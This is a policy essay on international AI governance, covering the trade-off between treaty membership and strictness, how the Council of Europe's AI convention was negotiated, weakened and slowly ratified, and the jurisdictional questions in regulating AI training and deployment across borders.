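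In that extreme case, a state that was sure the others were complying would have less reason to cheat, because cheating would destroy the safety it had been enjoying. It might still cheat if it thought it could win a decisive advantage. But a state that doubted even one of the others would see little point in holding back, so verification would do more to attract members than softer wording would.

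The assumption that every unit is worth the same *b* may also be wrong. A little restraint may be useless, with states gaining only once the total passes some threshold. If the threshold were 60 units, the treaties in the table that produce 26, 32 and 55 would all be worthless, and the one that produces 72 would work. At a threshold of 100, none of them would work. In that case, a weak text would be a useful first step only if later texts raised the total past the threshold.

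A threshold can also hold a coalition together. If a treaty has just enough members to reach it, each knows that leaving would lose the whole benefit. Drafters can create a similar effect with a clause requiring a minimum number of ratifications before the treaty takes effect. Finus cites research showing that such clauses can make treaties more successful and notes that almost all environmental agreements have one. But the clause has to cover the states that matter, which gives each of them a veto over the treaty taking effect, as with the nuclear test ban treaty.

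### Giving states different duties

The trade-off depends heavily on the assumption that every member must accept the same duty. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, shows this with eleven states lined up from the most to the least willing to cut pollution. If all eleven vote on a single limit, they choose the one the sixth state prefers, because it is in the middle. If only the first five join, they choose the third state's preferred limit, which is stricter. Adding reluctant states therefore weakens the treaty for everyone. But many real treaties set different duties for different members, as the Kyoto Protocol did with emission levels.

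Gilligan then modelled a negotiation in which one state proposes a separate limit for each of the others. In a numerical example, four states would each emit 1 unit of pollution without an agreement, and a fifth would emit 2.

| | Treaty with all five states | Treaty without the fifth state |
|---|---|---|
| State that proposes the treaty | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Each of the three other willing states | 0.11 | 0.33 |
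| Fifth state | 1.34 | 2.00 |
| Total pollution | 2.18 | 3.47 |

Including the reluctant fifth state makes the treaty deeper. That state cuts its pollution by only a third, but this benefits the others enough that they will accept much stricter limits in return. Without it, the treaty would lose that cut and the others would reduce their own pollution by less.

The result depends on the convenient assumption that a treaty fails for that round unless every invited state accepts it. Gilligan's figures show that without this rule, the fifth state would rather stay out and benefit from the others' cuts. He calls this a limitation of the model. He therefore shows that giving states different duties removes one cause of the trade-off, the need to lower every member's duties to the level of the most reluctant. States would still be tempted to let others do the work.

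Giving states different duties suits AI fairly well because they have such different things to offer. The few states with leading developers could limit or test training runs. States that make chips or chip-making equipment could report large sales, and the rest could agree not to host data centres that avoid the rules. Negotiating these duties would be slow. Thompson and Verdier argue in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that a single offer to every state wastes incentives on states that would have complied for less, while tailoring a deal to each state takes much more negotiation.

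Drafters could also split the subject into separate agreements. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, recommended separate but linked climate agreements on individual gases, partly because he doubted that strong trade restrictions against countries outside a single large treaty would be credible. For AI, an agreement on incident reports could be open to all states, and a much stricter one on training could begin with the few states that do it.

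### What happened with environmental treaties

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested the trade-off on 211 environmental treaties and protocols that were open to every country. They recorded whether each text had features such as a numerical target or a procedure for settling disputes. They then compared the number of ratifications by 2006, adjusting for each text's subject and how long it had been open.

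| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | 30% fewer |
| Monitoring | No significant difference |
| Enforcement | No significant difference |
| Dispute settlement | 29% more |
| Aid open to all members | 79% more |
| Aid for developing countries | 648% more |
| Its own secretariat | 34% fewer |

Numerical targets reduced ratifications, but aid for developing countries increased them by far more, multiplying them by about seven and a half. The Montreal Protocol on substances that damage the ozone layer, which has numerical targets, monitoring, enforcement and aid, had 164 ratifications by 2006, while the Convention on the High Seas, which has none of these, had 59. Bernauer and his co-authors concluded that negotiators don't necessarily have to weaken a treaty to attract members.

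This is encouraging, but the study compares only treaties that governments concluded. States may have kept the hardest problems off the agenda, or weakened the text until most of them could accept it. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge this and say they have probably underestimated how much specific targets discourage states from joining. They also can't rule out that most of the monitoring and enforcement clauses were too weak to deter anyone. The very large effect of aid may arise partly because drafters include aid when a treaty needs poor countries to join.

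The study also measures something narrower than depth, because a numerical target can be very easy to meet, as Russia's was under the Kyoto Protocol. The study mostly shows that precise wording keeps some states out and that oversight, at least of the usual mild kind, keeps out few or none. A drafter who removes the monitoring clause to attract more states may therefore not attract any.

Its count also gives every ratification equal weight, which is a serious drawback for AI because the ratifications that matter most would come from the United States and China. Aid is unlikely to persuade either of them, but governments that want computing power, training for officials or access to advanced models might well sign a stricter text to get that help.

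The trade-off between how many states join and how much the text requires of them may also change over a treaty's life. Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that large groups of states struggle to agree on deep trade commitments at first, because they want different things, but that follow-up agreements should not show the trade-off. The Council of Europe's AI convention is a first agreement among dozens of governments, so it is an obvious place to look for the trade-off in AI.

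### What voters prefer

A government that needs domestic approval has to consider what the public will accept. Bechtel and Scheve (2012), in *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation*, surveyed 2,000 people each in France, Germany and Britain and 2,500 in the United States. They showed each person four pairs of imaginary climate agreements and asked which agreement in each pair they preferred. The agreements' features, including cost, the number of countries and the penalty for missing a target, varied at random, so the researchers could measure each feature's effect separately.

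Cost had the largest effect on support. An agreement that cost 1 percent of national income received 10 percentage points less support than one that cost 0.5 percent. Support was also 9 points higher with 80 participating countries than with 20, and 15 points higher with 160. By these figures, expanding membership from 20 to 160 countries would make up for an extra cost of somewhat less than 1 percent of national income.

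Voters in this survey wanted an agreement with low costs, many members and at least light enforcement. They preferred monitoring by an independent commission to governments monitoring themselves. They also preferred a small penalty to none, although this was clear only in France and Germany, and larger penalties reduced support by 2 to 5 points. A vague text with no monitoring might satisfy these voters on cost and membership, but it would lack the monitoring they valued.

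Gallego and colleagues ran a similar experiment on AI in mid-2024, with 45,135 people in the six countries whose investment they had added up. The hypothetical agreements varied in how many countries joined, who wrote the proposal, how states would enforce it and which risk it covered. People most strongly preferred wide participation, and they also favoured some enforcement over none. But the experiment left out cost, which had the largest effect on support for climate agreements. Respondents could therefore choose 160 countries and global enforcement without considering slower growth or losing a lead over China.

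Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, studied something closer to that choice. In December 2025 they asked 14,239 people in seven countries to compare rules that promoted innovation with rules that put safety first, and national rules with international ones. Overall, respondents preferred safety-first rules by 12 percentage points and international rules by only about a quarter as much. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules, Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules.

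Public support for international rules is weakest in the United States and China, the two countries whose participation matters most. Neither public appears to be pushing its government towards a treaty, though American voters don't seem to be blocking one either. Public opinion probably matters less in China, where the leadership decides without a public vote.

A vague promise is a poor way to win over the American and Chinese publics. In *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, Li (2026) found that Americans and Chinese people each trusted their own government most on AI and the rival government least. If an agreement let each government judge its own compliance, each public would have to rely on the rival government to judge itself honestly. Independent monitoring would require less trust in that government, even though it makes the text stronger.

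In *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement*, Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer surveyed about 3,000 people in China and 3,000 in the United States, giving them different information about what other countries were doing. They concluded that other countries' failures to cut emissions were unlikely to undermine support for the Paris Agreement. Cheating would test public support for an AI agreement more severely, because a country that secretly broke a limit on training could gain a military advantage over the countries that kept to it.

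## How the Council of Europe's AI treaty was weakened, and who ratified it

The officials who drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention repeatedly had to choose between a stricter text and more members. Their published drafts show what they removed, but it is harder to tell who asked for each change because the delegations negotiated in confidence. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a study for the Global Public Policy Institute, a Berlin think tank, reconstructs the delegations' positions largely from interviews and press reports.

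### The mandate and the states in the room

In May 2019 the Committee of Ministers, which represents the Council of Europe's member governments, called for a study of whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. An expert committee reported in December 2020. According to Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, one option in the study was a framework convention, which sets broad principles and gives each state wide discretion over how to apply them. An ordinary convention would have contained more concrete duties and given rights to individuals. The experts saw advantages in a framework convention because detailed rules might be premature, rigid rules could obstruct innovation, and states would join more readily. The convention's vagueness was therefore partly deliberate, and one reason for it was to attract members.

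When drafting began, negotiators had not settled whether the treaty would be a framework convention. The title of the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has "Framework" in square brackets, which treaty drafters put around undecided wording. The committee had removed the brackets by July 2023, when it issued the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

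A new Committee on Artificial Intelligence ran the negotiations from 2022. All 46 member states had votes. The Council of Europe lists eleven other states that took part without a vote: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. China, India, Russia and every African state were absent. Cameroon and Ghana became observers only in 2025, after the text was final (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*).

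The United States and the European Commission dominated the talks, although neither had a vote of its own. The Commission negotiated for all 27 EU states. It deliberately slowed the work until those states gave it a mandate in November 2022, because the EU was still writing its AI Act and did not want a treaty that contradicted the Act. Serious bargaining began only in spring 2023. Sixty-eight people from civil society, universities and industry could attend the plenary sessions, but governments kept them out of the group that wrote the text.

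### Who wanted companies left out, and who wanted security left out

The sharpest dispute was over private companies. The Commission wanted the treaty to cover them unless a state opted out. The United States wanted it to cover only public bodies and their contractors, and to let each state decide whether to go further. American negotiators said Washington could sign only on these terms. Putnam's theory describes this kind of threat. It was believable because Congress had not passed a general AI law, so the Biden administration could instruct federal agencies but had little power over companies. Canada, Japan and Britain backed the American position.

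EU governments could accept a softer treaty without weakening regulation at home, because the AI Act would bind companies in the EU whatever the treaty required. Hoxtell reports that Germany, France and six other EU governments, along with the Commission, cared more about wide membership than about an ambitious text. Company attendance at plenary sessions fell considerably after the July 2023 draft came out, because companies could see by then that the treaty would create no direct duties for them.

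The United States was only partly responsible for the treaty's weakness, because on national security the two sides' positions were reversed. American officials wanted the treaty to cover security uses of AI, so that a government such as China's could not join without accepting limits on its own security services. But EU states had insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act, and they gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the treaty. The United States eventually accepted the exclusion.

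Governments also resisted detailed rules on research because they feared these would stifle innovation. This caused much less argument, since hardly any government wanted such rules. The negotiators finished in March 2024, and the Committee of Ministers adopted the convention on 17 May.

### What disappeared between the drafts

Stoyanova compared the published drafts with the adopted text and found that the drafters had lowered the level of protection.

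| Subject | Drafts of June 2022 and January 2023 | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Private companies | Same coverage as public bodies | Each state decides how to address the risks |
| People affected by AI | Rights to see records, to have a human review and to know they are dealing with AI | State measures on information, complaints and notice, with no right to human review |
| Levels of risk | Three levels, with bans at the top | No levels, and a duty to assess whether a ban is needed |
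| Public-sector systems | A legal basis, and a prior check that the system is necessary and proportionate | No equivalent clause |

The draft treaty lost both its direct coverage of companies and the rights of individuals in July 2023. The levels of risk were also removed very early. Stoyanova could not document why, because the states' positions remain secret.

If a welfare office used software to refuse somebody a benefit, the early drafts would have given that person a right to human review. The adopted text requires the state to take measures to give the person enough information to contest the decision and a way to complain to an authority, but only if the system could significantly affect human rights. This duty applies only as far as the state's existing international obligations require remedies, and only in a way that fits its legal system.

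Some changes strengthened the treaty. Civil society groups helped to secure Article 16, which requires states to have measures for assessing and reducing the risks AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

### What the adopted text requires

As a compromise on companies, Article 3(1)(b) lets each party either apply the treaty's principles to them or address the risks by "other appropriate measures". Hoxtell calls this an opt-in and describes most private activity as exempt. That goes slightly too far, because a party that did nothing about companies would be in breach. But the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, a non-binding guide to the treaty, allows voluntary measures and does not require new legislation. A government could probably comply by backing an industry code of conduct. It may also change its declared choice at any time, so a new government could drop the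 stricter option by sending a letter.

The treaty excludes national defence entirely. States can choose whether to apply it to national security, on the understanding that their security agencies still respect international law and democratic institutions. Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, said in Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* that the treaty would not affect, for example, how Israel, one of the signatories, uses AI to select targets in Gaza. The treaty also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

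Within these limits, most duties are loose. Parties must "adopt or maintain" measures, so a state whose laws already comply need not change anything. Some clauses only require a party to "seek to ensure" a result, or to act "as appropriate". The central duty, in Article 4, is to keep AI consistent with the state's existing human rights obligations.

The Explanatory Report makes that central duty even less clear. It describes Article 4 as an obligation to achieve a result, with each state free to choose the means. Stoyanova objects that human rights law does not treat a state's duty to prevent harm this way. To find a breach, a court must establish not only that harm occurred, but also that the authorities knew or should have known about the risk and could reasonably have been expected to act. Stoyanova suspects that the drafters were unsure how demanding the duties should be, or could not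 agree.

A few clauses are firmer. Each party must have an independent body with adequate powers and resources to oversee compliance. The treaty allows only one reservation, which lets federal states limit their commitments to fit the division of powers between central and regional government. Even a state that uses it must apply the treaty to its central government.

The treaty's follow-up mechanism is mild. Once the treaty is in force, the parties will meet in a Conference of the Parties, which can discuss problems, interpret the text and make recommendations. Each party must send the conference a report within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference cannot impose penalties, and parties must settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. A party can leave with about three months' notice.

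### What it means for developers of general-purpose models

The convention puts duties on states and has no special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. Suppose the convention is in force, Ukraine has ratified it, and an American company trains such a model for six months and then offers it to customers in France and Ukraine.

The training would normally count as research and development, so the treaty would not apply to it. After the release, the EU would apply its AI Act, as it would without the treaty. Ukraine, which has chosen "other appropriate measures", would not have to apply the treaty's testing provisions to the company. But if a Ukrainian ministry bought the model to process asylum claims, the treaty would apply in full to the ministry's use, and Ukraine would need measures that require, "where appropriate", testing before first use.

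The treaty wouldn't require either party to limit what the model can do. If the model could help someone design a biological weapon, a government might argue that this threatens the right to life, but the treaty has no clause on dangerous capabilities. It also doesn't limit training or require developers to report serious incidents to an international body.

States are unlikely to fill this gap with their existing laws alone. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions that host no leading developer, counting the EU as one. They found no binding requirement outside the EU for developers to evaluate their models.

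### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 and had ten signatories that day, including the EU, Britain and the United States. Canada and Japan signed on the last day of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, and the register at Overheid.nl showed no other ratification in late October.

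According to the register, Britain and Norway have signed the treaty but not ratified it, and France has not signed separately. Some websites contradict the register. For example, an August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) announced that all three countries had ratified the treaty and that it would enter into force on 1 November 2025.

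No other EU state has signed separately either, because the EU signed for all of them. The signature count is therefore lower than the number of countries it represents. When the Council of Europe says that every G7 country has signed, it is counting France, Germany and Italy through the EU. All but four of the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU have signed. The exceptions are Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye.

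It also makes entry into force harder. The treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU's ratification counts toward the five but not toward the three, because the EU is not a member state. Unless EU governments start joining separately, those three must come from the 19 member states outside the EU instead of from all 46. If four more ratifications had arrived in December 2026, the treaty would have entered into force in April 2027.

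### The declarations

Only the EU, Norway and Ukraine have declared how they will treat private companies. The other 18 signatories can wait until they ratify, so Britain, Japan, Canada and the United States have not yet had to choose.

The EU chose to apply the treaty's principles and duties to companies, which is the stricter option. But it will do so through the AI Act, and its declaration covers companies that market, supply or use AI systems within the EU. A European company that built a system solely for customers elsewhere would seem to fall outside that wording. The EU could hardly have chosen the looser option after arguing that the treaty should cover companies, and its own law made the stricter one easy to adopt.

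Ukraine also declared that the convention will not apply in areas Russia occupies until Ukraine has regained full control of them. This means Ukraine does not have to answer for AI systems the occupying power uses there. The declaration does not count as a reservation, because Article 32 lets each party specify the territory to which the treaty applies.

### Why ratification has been slow

When the treaty opened for signature, the Council of Europe's secretary general, Marija Pejčinović Burić, said she hoped ratifications would follow quickly, Eunews reported. Governments seldom explain why they have not ratified a treaty, so their reasons must be inferred mostly from their actions.

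Parliaments take time to ratify treaties, and two years is not extraordinary. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which also needed five ratifications, three of them from member states, opened in November 2001 and entered into force in July 2004. Its fifth ratification came after about 28 months, while the AI convention had one ratification after 27. Convention 108+, which updates the organisation's data protection treaty, is a poor comparison because it needed 38 ratifications even under the easier of its two routes. It opened in October 2018 and was still not in force five years later.

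Governments can also move faster when they care enough. In May 2026 the Committee of Ministers approved a special tribunal for Russia's aggression against Ukraine. By late November nine countries had completed the domestic procedures to join, according to Fakti.bg's *Ukraine calls for swift ratifications of tribunal against Russia*. They included Britain, Iceland and Norway, which had all signed the AI convention on its first day. Joining the tribunal may require less legal work than ratifying a treaty on AI, and a war is more urgent, so this mostly suggests that the AI convention is a low priority.

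A lack of domestic AI law fits the record better as an explanation for why states have not ratified. The only party to ratify already had a detailed AI law, and North Macedonia planned to align its own law before ratifying. A government could argue that the treaty lets it rely on existing measures, but it would still need an independent oversight body and a complaints procedure. If this explanation is right, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein are good candidates to ratify next. They adopt much of the EU's market law through the European Economic Area, and together they would meet the treaty's requirement for ratification by three Council of Europe member states.

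Loss of interest best explains the American case. Hoxtell considers ratification highly unlikely under the Trump administration and sees a wider shift among governments towards competitiveness and security. This explanation is less convincing for the smaller European states. Several of them signed in 2025 and 2026, well after the political mood had changed, although signing requires little of them.

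Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer, suggests that some governments are also wary of the future conference. It could not punish anyone, but its interpretations could gradually narrow what governments felt free to do at home. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio, Jimoh thinks governments may be especially cautious when their competitors have not accepted similar duties.

That fear is reasonable in principle, but the timing suggests it isn't the main cause of the delay. The conference cannot meet until the treaty is in force, and it must then adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within a year. A government worried about the conference would have good reason to join early and help write those rules. It could also ratify now and take credit, knowing that the treaty would not bind it until four other signatories had ratified. Domestic preparation and low priority probably explain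 most of the delay, with a change of government explaining the American part.

### Jimoh's "expressive hard law"

Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law" because it is a treaty, but one that governments have so far used mainly to show what they support. They can take credit for backing the first binding AI treaty without having to change anything at home yet, because its wording is loose and it has no working conference. Jimoh still sees the signatures as more than show, because signatories already have a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose.

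The idea explains why 21 signatures could produce so little, but it is hard to test so early. A government that signed only for its reputation and one that is slowly preparing legislation would both have signed without ratifying, though they will be easier to tell apart in a few years. The label would also fit less well once the treaty was in force, because governments would then have to report on what they had done.

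### Whether the flexible wording was worth it

Campaign groups objected to the concessions while governments were still making them. Digitale Gesellschaft (2023) published a civil society statement asking the drafters not to reduce rights in existing conventions to "mere principles". EDRi's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* made a similar case against the exemptions for security and defence. The campaigners' best argument was that private firms design and run much of the AI that affects people's rights, so a treaty that is firm only about public bodies leaves much of the problem to national discretion.

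Thomas Schneider, who chaired the negotiations, defended the treaty as binding but flexible enough for states with different legal systems. Broad duties can also stay useful longer than detailed ones, and Hoxtell points to the Budapest Convention, which is still in use after more than twenty years. The Council of Europe has meanwhile produced HUDERIA, a voluntary method for assessing AI's effects on human rights. Thirty countries took part in a training session on it in June 2025, so some practical work has begun without waiting for ratifications.

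Stoyanova argues that a vague treaty can protect people where a precise law does not. The EU's AI Act classifies certain sensitive uses, such as examining asylum claims, as high-risk. But a system with a listed use is not considered high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a "narrow procedural task". A developer can therefore try to avoid the strict rules by describing a product as a minor aid to an official's decision. The convention has no high-risk category, so its general duties cover every system within its scope.

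This is a good argument against equating precision with strength, but it depends on someone enforcing the general duties, which the conference cannot do. National courts might use the convention to interpret existing rights, and so might the European Court of Human Rights, which hears cases against the Council of Europe's member states. Until judges do so, a state risks little by reading its duties narrowly.

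In *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us*, Mahmoud Javadi accepted both sides of the argument, praising the treaty as a diplomatic achievement but warning that its exemptions were a bad sign for similar efforts at the UN. The ratification record doesn't yet settle which side is right. Loose wording was not enough to produce quick ratifications, but nobody offered governments a stricter treaty, so we can't tell whether one would have done better. Britain, Canada and Japan also wanted freedom in how they treated private companies, so a firmer text might have lost their signatures as well as the American one.

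Negotiators loosened the rules on companies largely so that the United States could sign, and the looser rules apply to every party even if the United States never ratifies. Tightening them later would be difficult because the Committee of Ministers must approve any amendment, and then every party must accept it.

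## Jurisdictional objections to rules on AI training and deployment

The AI convention barely covers training and lets each state choose how to deal with companies. A treaty that went further would have to settle which state controls a company that trains a model in one country and sells it in another. Governments tend to object when this question arises, usually by citing sovereignty. Some of their objections concern real limits on a state's legal authority, while others only reflect a government's reluctance to have an agreement.

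### What international law lets a state regulate

Jurisdiction covers making rules, judging and enforcing, and international law gives states fairly wide freedom to make rules. A state may regulate what happens on its territory and what its nationals, including companies incorporated under its law, do anywhere in the world. More controversially, it may regulate conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home. Competition authorities often rely on effects, and in the *Intel* case of 2017 the EU's highest court accepted this basis for conduct whose effects in the EU were foreseeable, immediate and substantial. Several states can have valid claims over the same conduct, and no general rule decides which claim takes priority.

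Enforcement is much more restricted, as the *Lotus* case shows. In August 1926 the *Lotus*, a French steamer, hit a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey arrested and tried the French officer of the watch. France argued that only French courts could try him. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's World Court, sided with Turkey. Its judges had split six to six, and the president cast the deciding vote.

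The court held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless international law permits it. It also held that a state has wide freedom to apply its laws and courts to events abroad unless a rule forbids it. Turkey could therefore try the officer once he was in Turkey, though it could not have sent police to France to arrest him. Lawyers have criticised the court's broad view of states' freedom to legislate ever since, and governments now usually justify such laws by pointing to a real link, such as the nationality of those involved or effects within their territory. The limit on enforcement still applies. A state can pass a law about a training run in another country, but its inspectors can't enter the data centre without that country's consent.

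Governments that call AI a domestic matter can cite Article 2(7) of the UN Charter. It bars the United Nations from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", except when the Security Council orders enforcement measures. The article restrains the UN but doesn't stop states from making treaties on AI or any other subject. In a 1923 opinion on French nationality decrees in Tunis and Morocco, the Permanent Court of International Justice said that what counts as domestic depends on how international relations develop. Once a state accepts a treaty obligation on a subject, it can no longer claim to the other parties that the subject is purely domestic.

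### One model and four states

Suppose a company incorporated in state B trains a model in a data centre in state A. It stores the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on servers in state C, runs the model there, and sells access to users in state D.

| State | Link to the model | Power over training | Power over deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Data centre | Can license, limit, inspect or stop it | Little, unless it set conditions before the weights left |
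| B | Company | Can forbid the company to train anywhere, but can't inspect in A | Can forbid the company to sell anywhere |
| C | Servers | None | Can require security measures or shut the servers down |
| D | Users | Can demand information about it as a condition of sale | Can set conditions, fine the company or block the service |

State A has the most direct control over training because it can turn off the power. State B has the widest legal reach, but it depends on A for evidence. State D's position is weaker than it looks in the table. If D fines the company and the company has no assets in D, D would have to ask B's courts to collect the money, and courts seldom enforce another country's regulatory penalties. D can still block the service, if its own users will tolerate losing access.

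Most states, like D, host no leading AI developer. Schwab and colleagues write that these states must govern models built by companies they can't license or tax. In the twenty jurisdictions they studied, prohibitions were nearly four times as likely to concern uses of an AI system as its capabilities. A regulator that can only forbid certain uses often has to wait until somebody causes harm before it can act.

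If the company publishes the weights, most of these powers disappear. Anyone in D with suitable hardware can run the model without the company's help, so D has to regulate its own users one by one. Shutting down the servers in C doesn't stop people from running copies elsewhere. State B can punish the company for publishing but can't recall the files. Only A and B could have prevented this, and they would have had to act before publication.

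A company could also avoid national limits on training by splitting the work among several countries. Suppose three states each ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations on their own territory. A company that needs 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations could perform 0.8 × 10²⁴ in each state and break no state's law. To prevent this, the states would have to count all the computation that goes into one model, wherever it happens, and share their records. They would need an agreement to do so, even if each state enforced its limit only at home.

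### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty Images, a photograph agency, sued the London company Stability AI in the English High Court for using its pictures to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. British copyright law covers copying in Britain, and Getty dropped its claim about the training itself during the trial in June 2025 because it had no evidence that the training took place there. Getty also sued in the United States.

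Getty then argued that letting people in Britain download the model amounted to importing an "infringing copy" of its photographs. In November 2025 the court rejected this argument because the model's weights did not store the photographs, though it later gave Getty permission to appeal on the point. Getty won only a narrow part of its trade mark claim, over watermarks in some images.

Stability AI is British, so Parliament could have claimed authority over its training of models abroad on the basis of nationality. Parliament could also have made lawful training a condition of selling the model in Britain. Because copyright law did neither, the case is better evidence of how easily a company can avoid a rule that covers only acts on national territory than of what international law would have allowed.

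### "AI is a domestic matter"

The United States made the best-known official refusal at a Security Council debate on 24 September 2025. Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said the country totally rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). According to the United Nations transcript, he said a better future depended partly on "the independence and sovereignty of nations".

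When the United States rejected international oversight of AI at the UN General Assembly, the Assembly had just set up a scientific panel on AI and an annual discussion among governments. The American statement was a weak legal objection to these two bodies because neither can regulate, and nobody at the UN had proposed to take over AI regulation. *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* reports that Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, replied that regulation would stay with sovereign states.

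In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) said AI governance "must be local" and dismissed international efforts as "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". By that standard, the United States could sign neither a weak agreement, which would be symbolic, nor a more demanding one, which would sacrifice self-determination.

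The United States is less absolute in practice, as the New Delhi declaration and the talks with China show. Officials planned to use the November talks to share ways of testing advanced AI, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Trump nevertheless opposed "any form of globalist regulation" at the Asia-Pacific summit that month, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026). A promise to China would restrict American sovereignty just as much as a promise to the UN would.

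China also appeals to sovereignty, but its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 supports UN discussions about an international AI institution, with "full respect for policies and practices among countries", according to Akin Gump's *Global AI Governance Initiative*. China can therefore favour a global institution and still reject particular rules.

### Security, companies and federal states

In the same Security Council speech, Kratsios said American national security uses of AI would meet the highest standards "found in the laws of the United States", but he offered no international standard. An exclusion for national security, like the one in the AI convention, is easy to write into a treaty on deployment, because a regulator can usually distinguish an army's targeting software from a bank's chatbot. It is much harder to write into a treaty on training, because both an army and a bank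 may use the same general-purpose model. A state could therefore keep a very large training run out of the treaty by calling it a defence project.

Russia's delegate raised a different security objection at that meeting. He argued that the Security Council was the wrong place to discuss military AI because Western states are overrepresented there, and that specialised bodies open to every state should do the work. He added that those bodies had not yet agreed on basic terminology. His objection about representation is fair, but leaving the work to those bodies would also postpone any rule for a long time.

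The dispute over private companies that shaped the AI convention also came up at the UN. Kratsios told the Security Council that American firms' systems were already "held to the highest standards of our commercial sector". Panama's foreign minister said at the same meeting that private development of AI "cannot continue to escape public scrutiny". International law doesn't settle the dispute. Treaties usually place duties on states, and a state can promise to regulate the companies under its control.

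A federal government may object that it can't bind its states or provinces. The AI convention allows for this in the one reservation it permits. The objection is strong in Canada, where a 1937 court ruling left provinces to implement treaties on matters within their jurisdiction. It is much weaker in the United States, where a treaty can override state law. In a December 2025 executive order, Trump complained of "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" for AI and told officials to challenge state laws in court, which would make it hard for his government to argue that it can't bind the states.

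States can deal with all of these objections by consent, whether by narrowing the treaty, allowing a reservation or changing their own law. The objection to foreign rules is harder to meet because it arises when one state regulates without another's agreement.

### Foreign rules on training done abroad

The EU AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It also covers some AI systems operated abroad if people use their output in the EU. The Act requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and according to its preamble, this applies regardless of where the training took place. A company planning to sell a very large model in the EU may have to notify the European Commission before training ends, once it knows the model will cross the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

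Vance had rules like these in mind at the Paris summit when he said America "cannot and will not accept" foreign pressure on its technology companies. The EU's legal answer is that it regulates access to its own market, as state D does in the example. It doesn't send inspectors to California, and a company can avoid the rules by not selling in Europe. The American complaint is better understood as economic, because Europe is a big market and a company may have to change how it trains a model in the United States to sell it in Europe.

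It isn't clear how far the Act changes behaviour abroad. Schwab and colleagues report two opposing arguments. The first is that a company can keep the same model everywhere and produce the extra documents only for European customers, because the documents cost little compared with training. The second is that European standards spread because the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and a separate model for each market would be too expensive. The first argument seems right for disclosure rules, but the second is more convincing for any measure that a developer must build in during training.

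China's official position gives some support to the EU. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs says countries should respect others' sovereignty and "strictly abide by their laws" when supplying them with AI. Russia told the Security Council that AI developers should comply with national laws. Even the governments that defend sovereignty most strongly tend to accept that a country buying AI has the right to regulate its deployment.

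The United States also regulates computing outside its borders. On 15 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule on renting advanced chips through data centres in third countries. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing limits on shipping the chips. Suppliers need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will provide large amounts of computing to a company based in China or another restricted country.

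National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure used in export law. That is the capacity of roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. A data centre that already has the chips may also need permission if it later starts serving a restricted customer. This adds a fifth state to the four-state example, which supplied the chips used in A and claims a say in who may rent them.

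The rule also closes some of the gaps in that example. It counts capacity across linked data centres, so a company can't avoid it by dividing the work among them. It also covers customers that train models on behalf of restricted companies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). But it dropped an earlier American control on exporting model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains, so it does little about weights stored in C.

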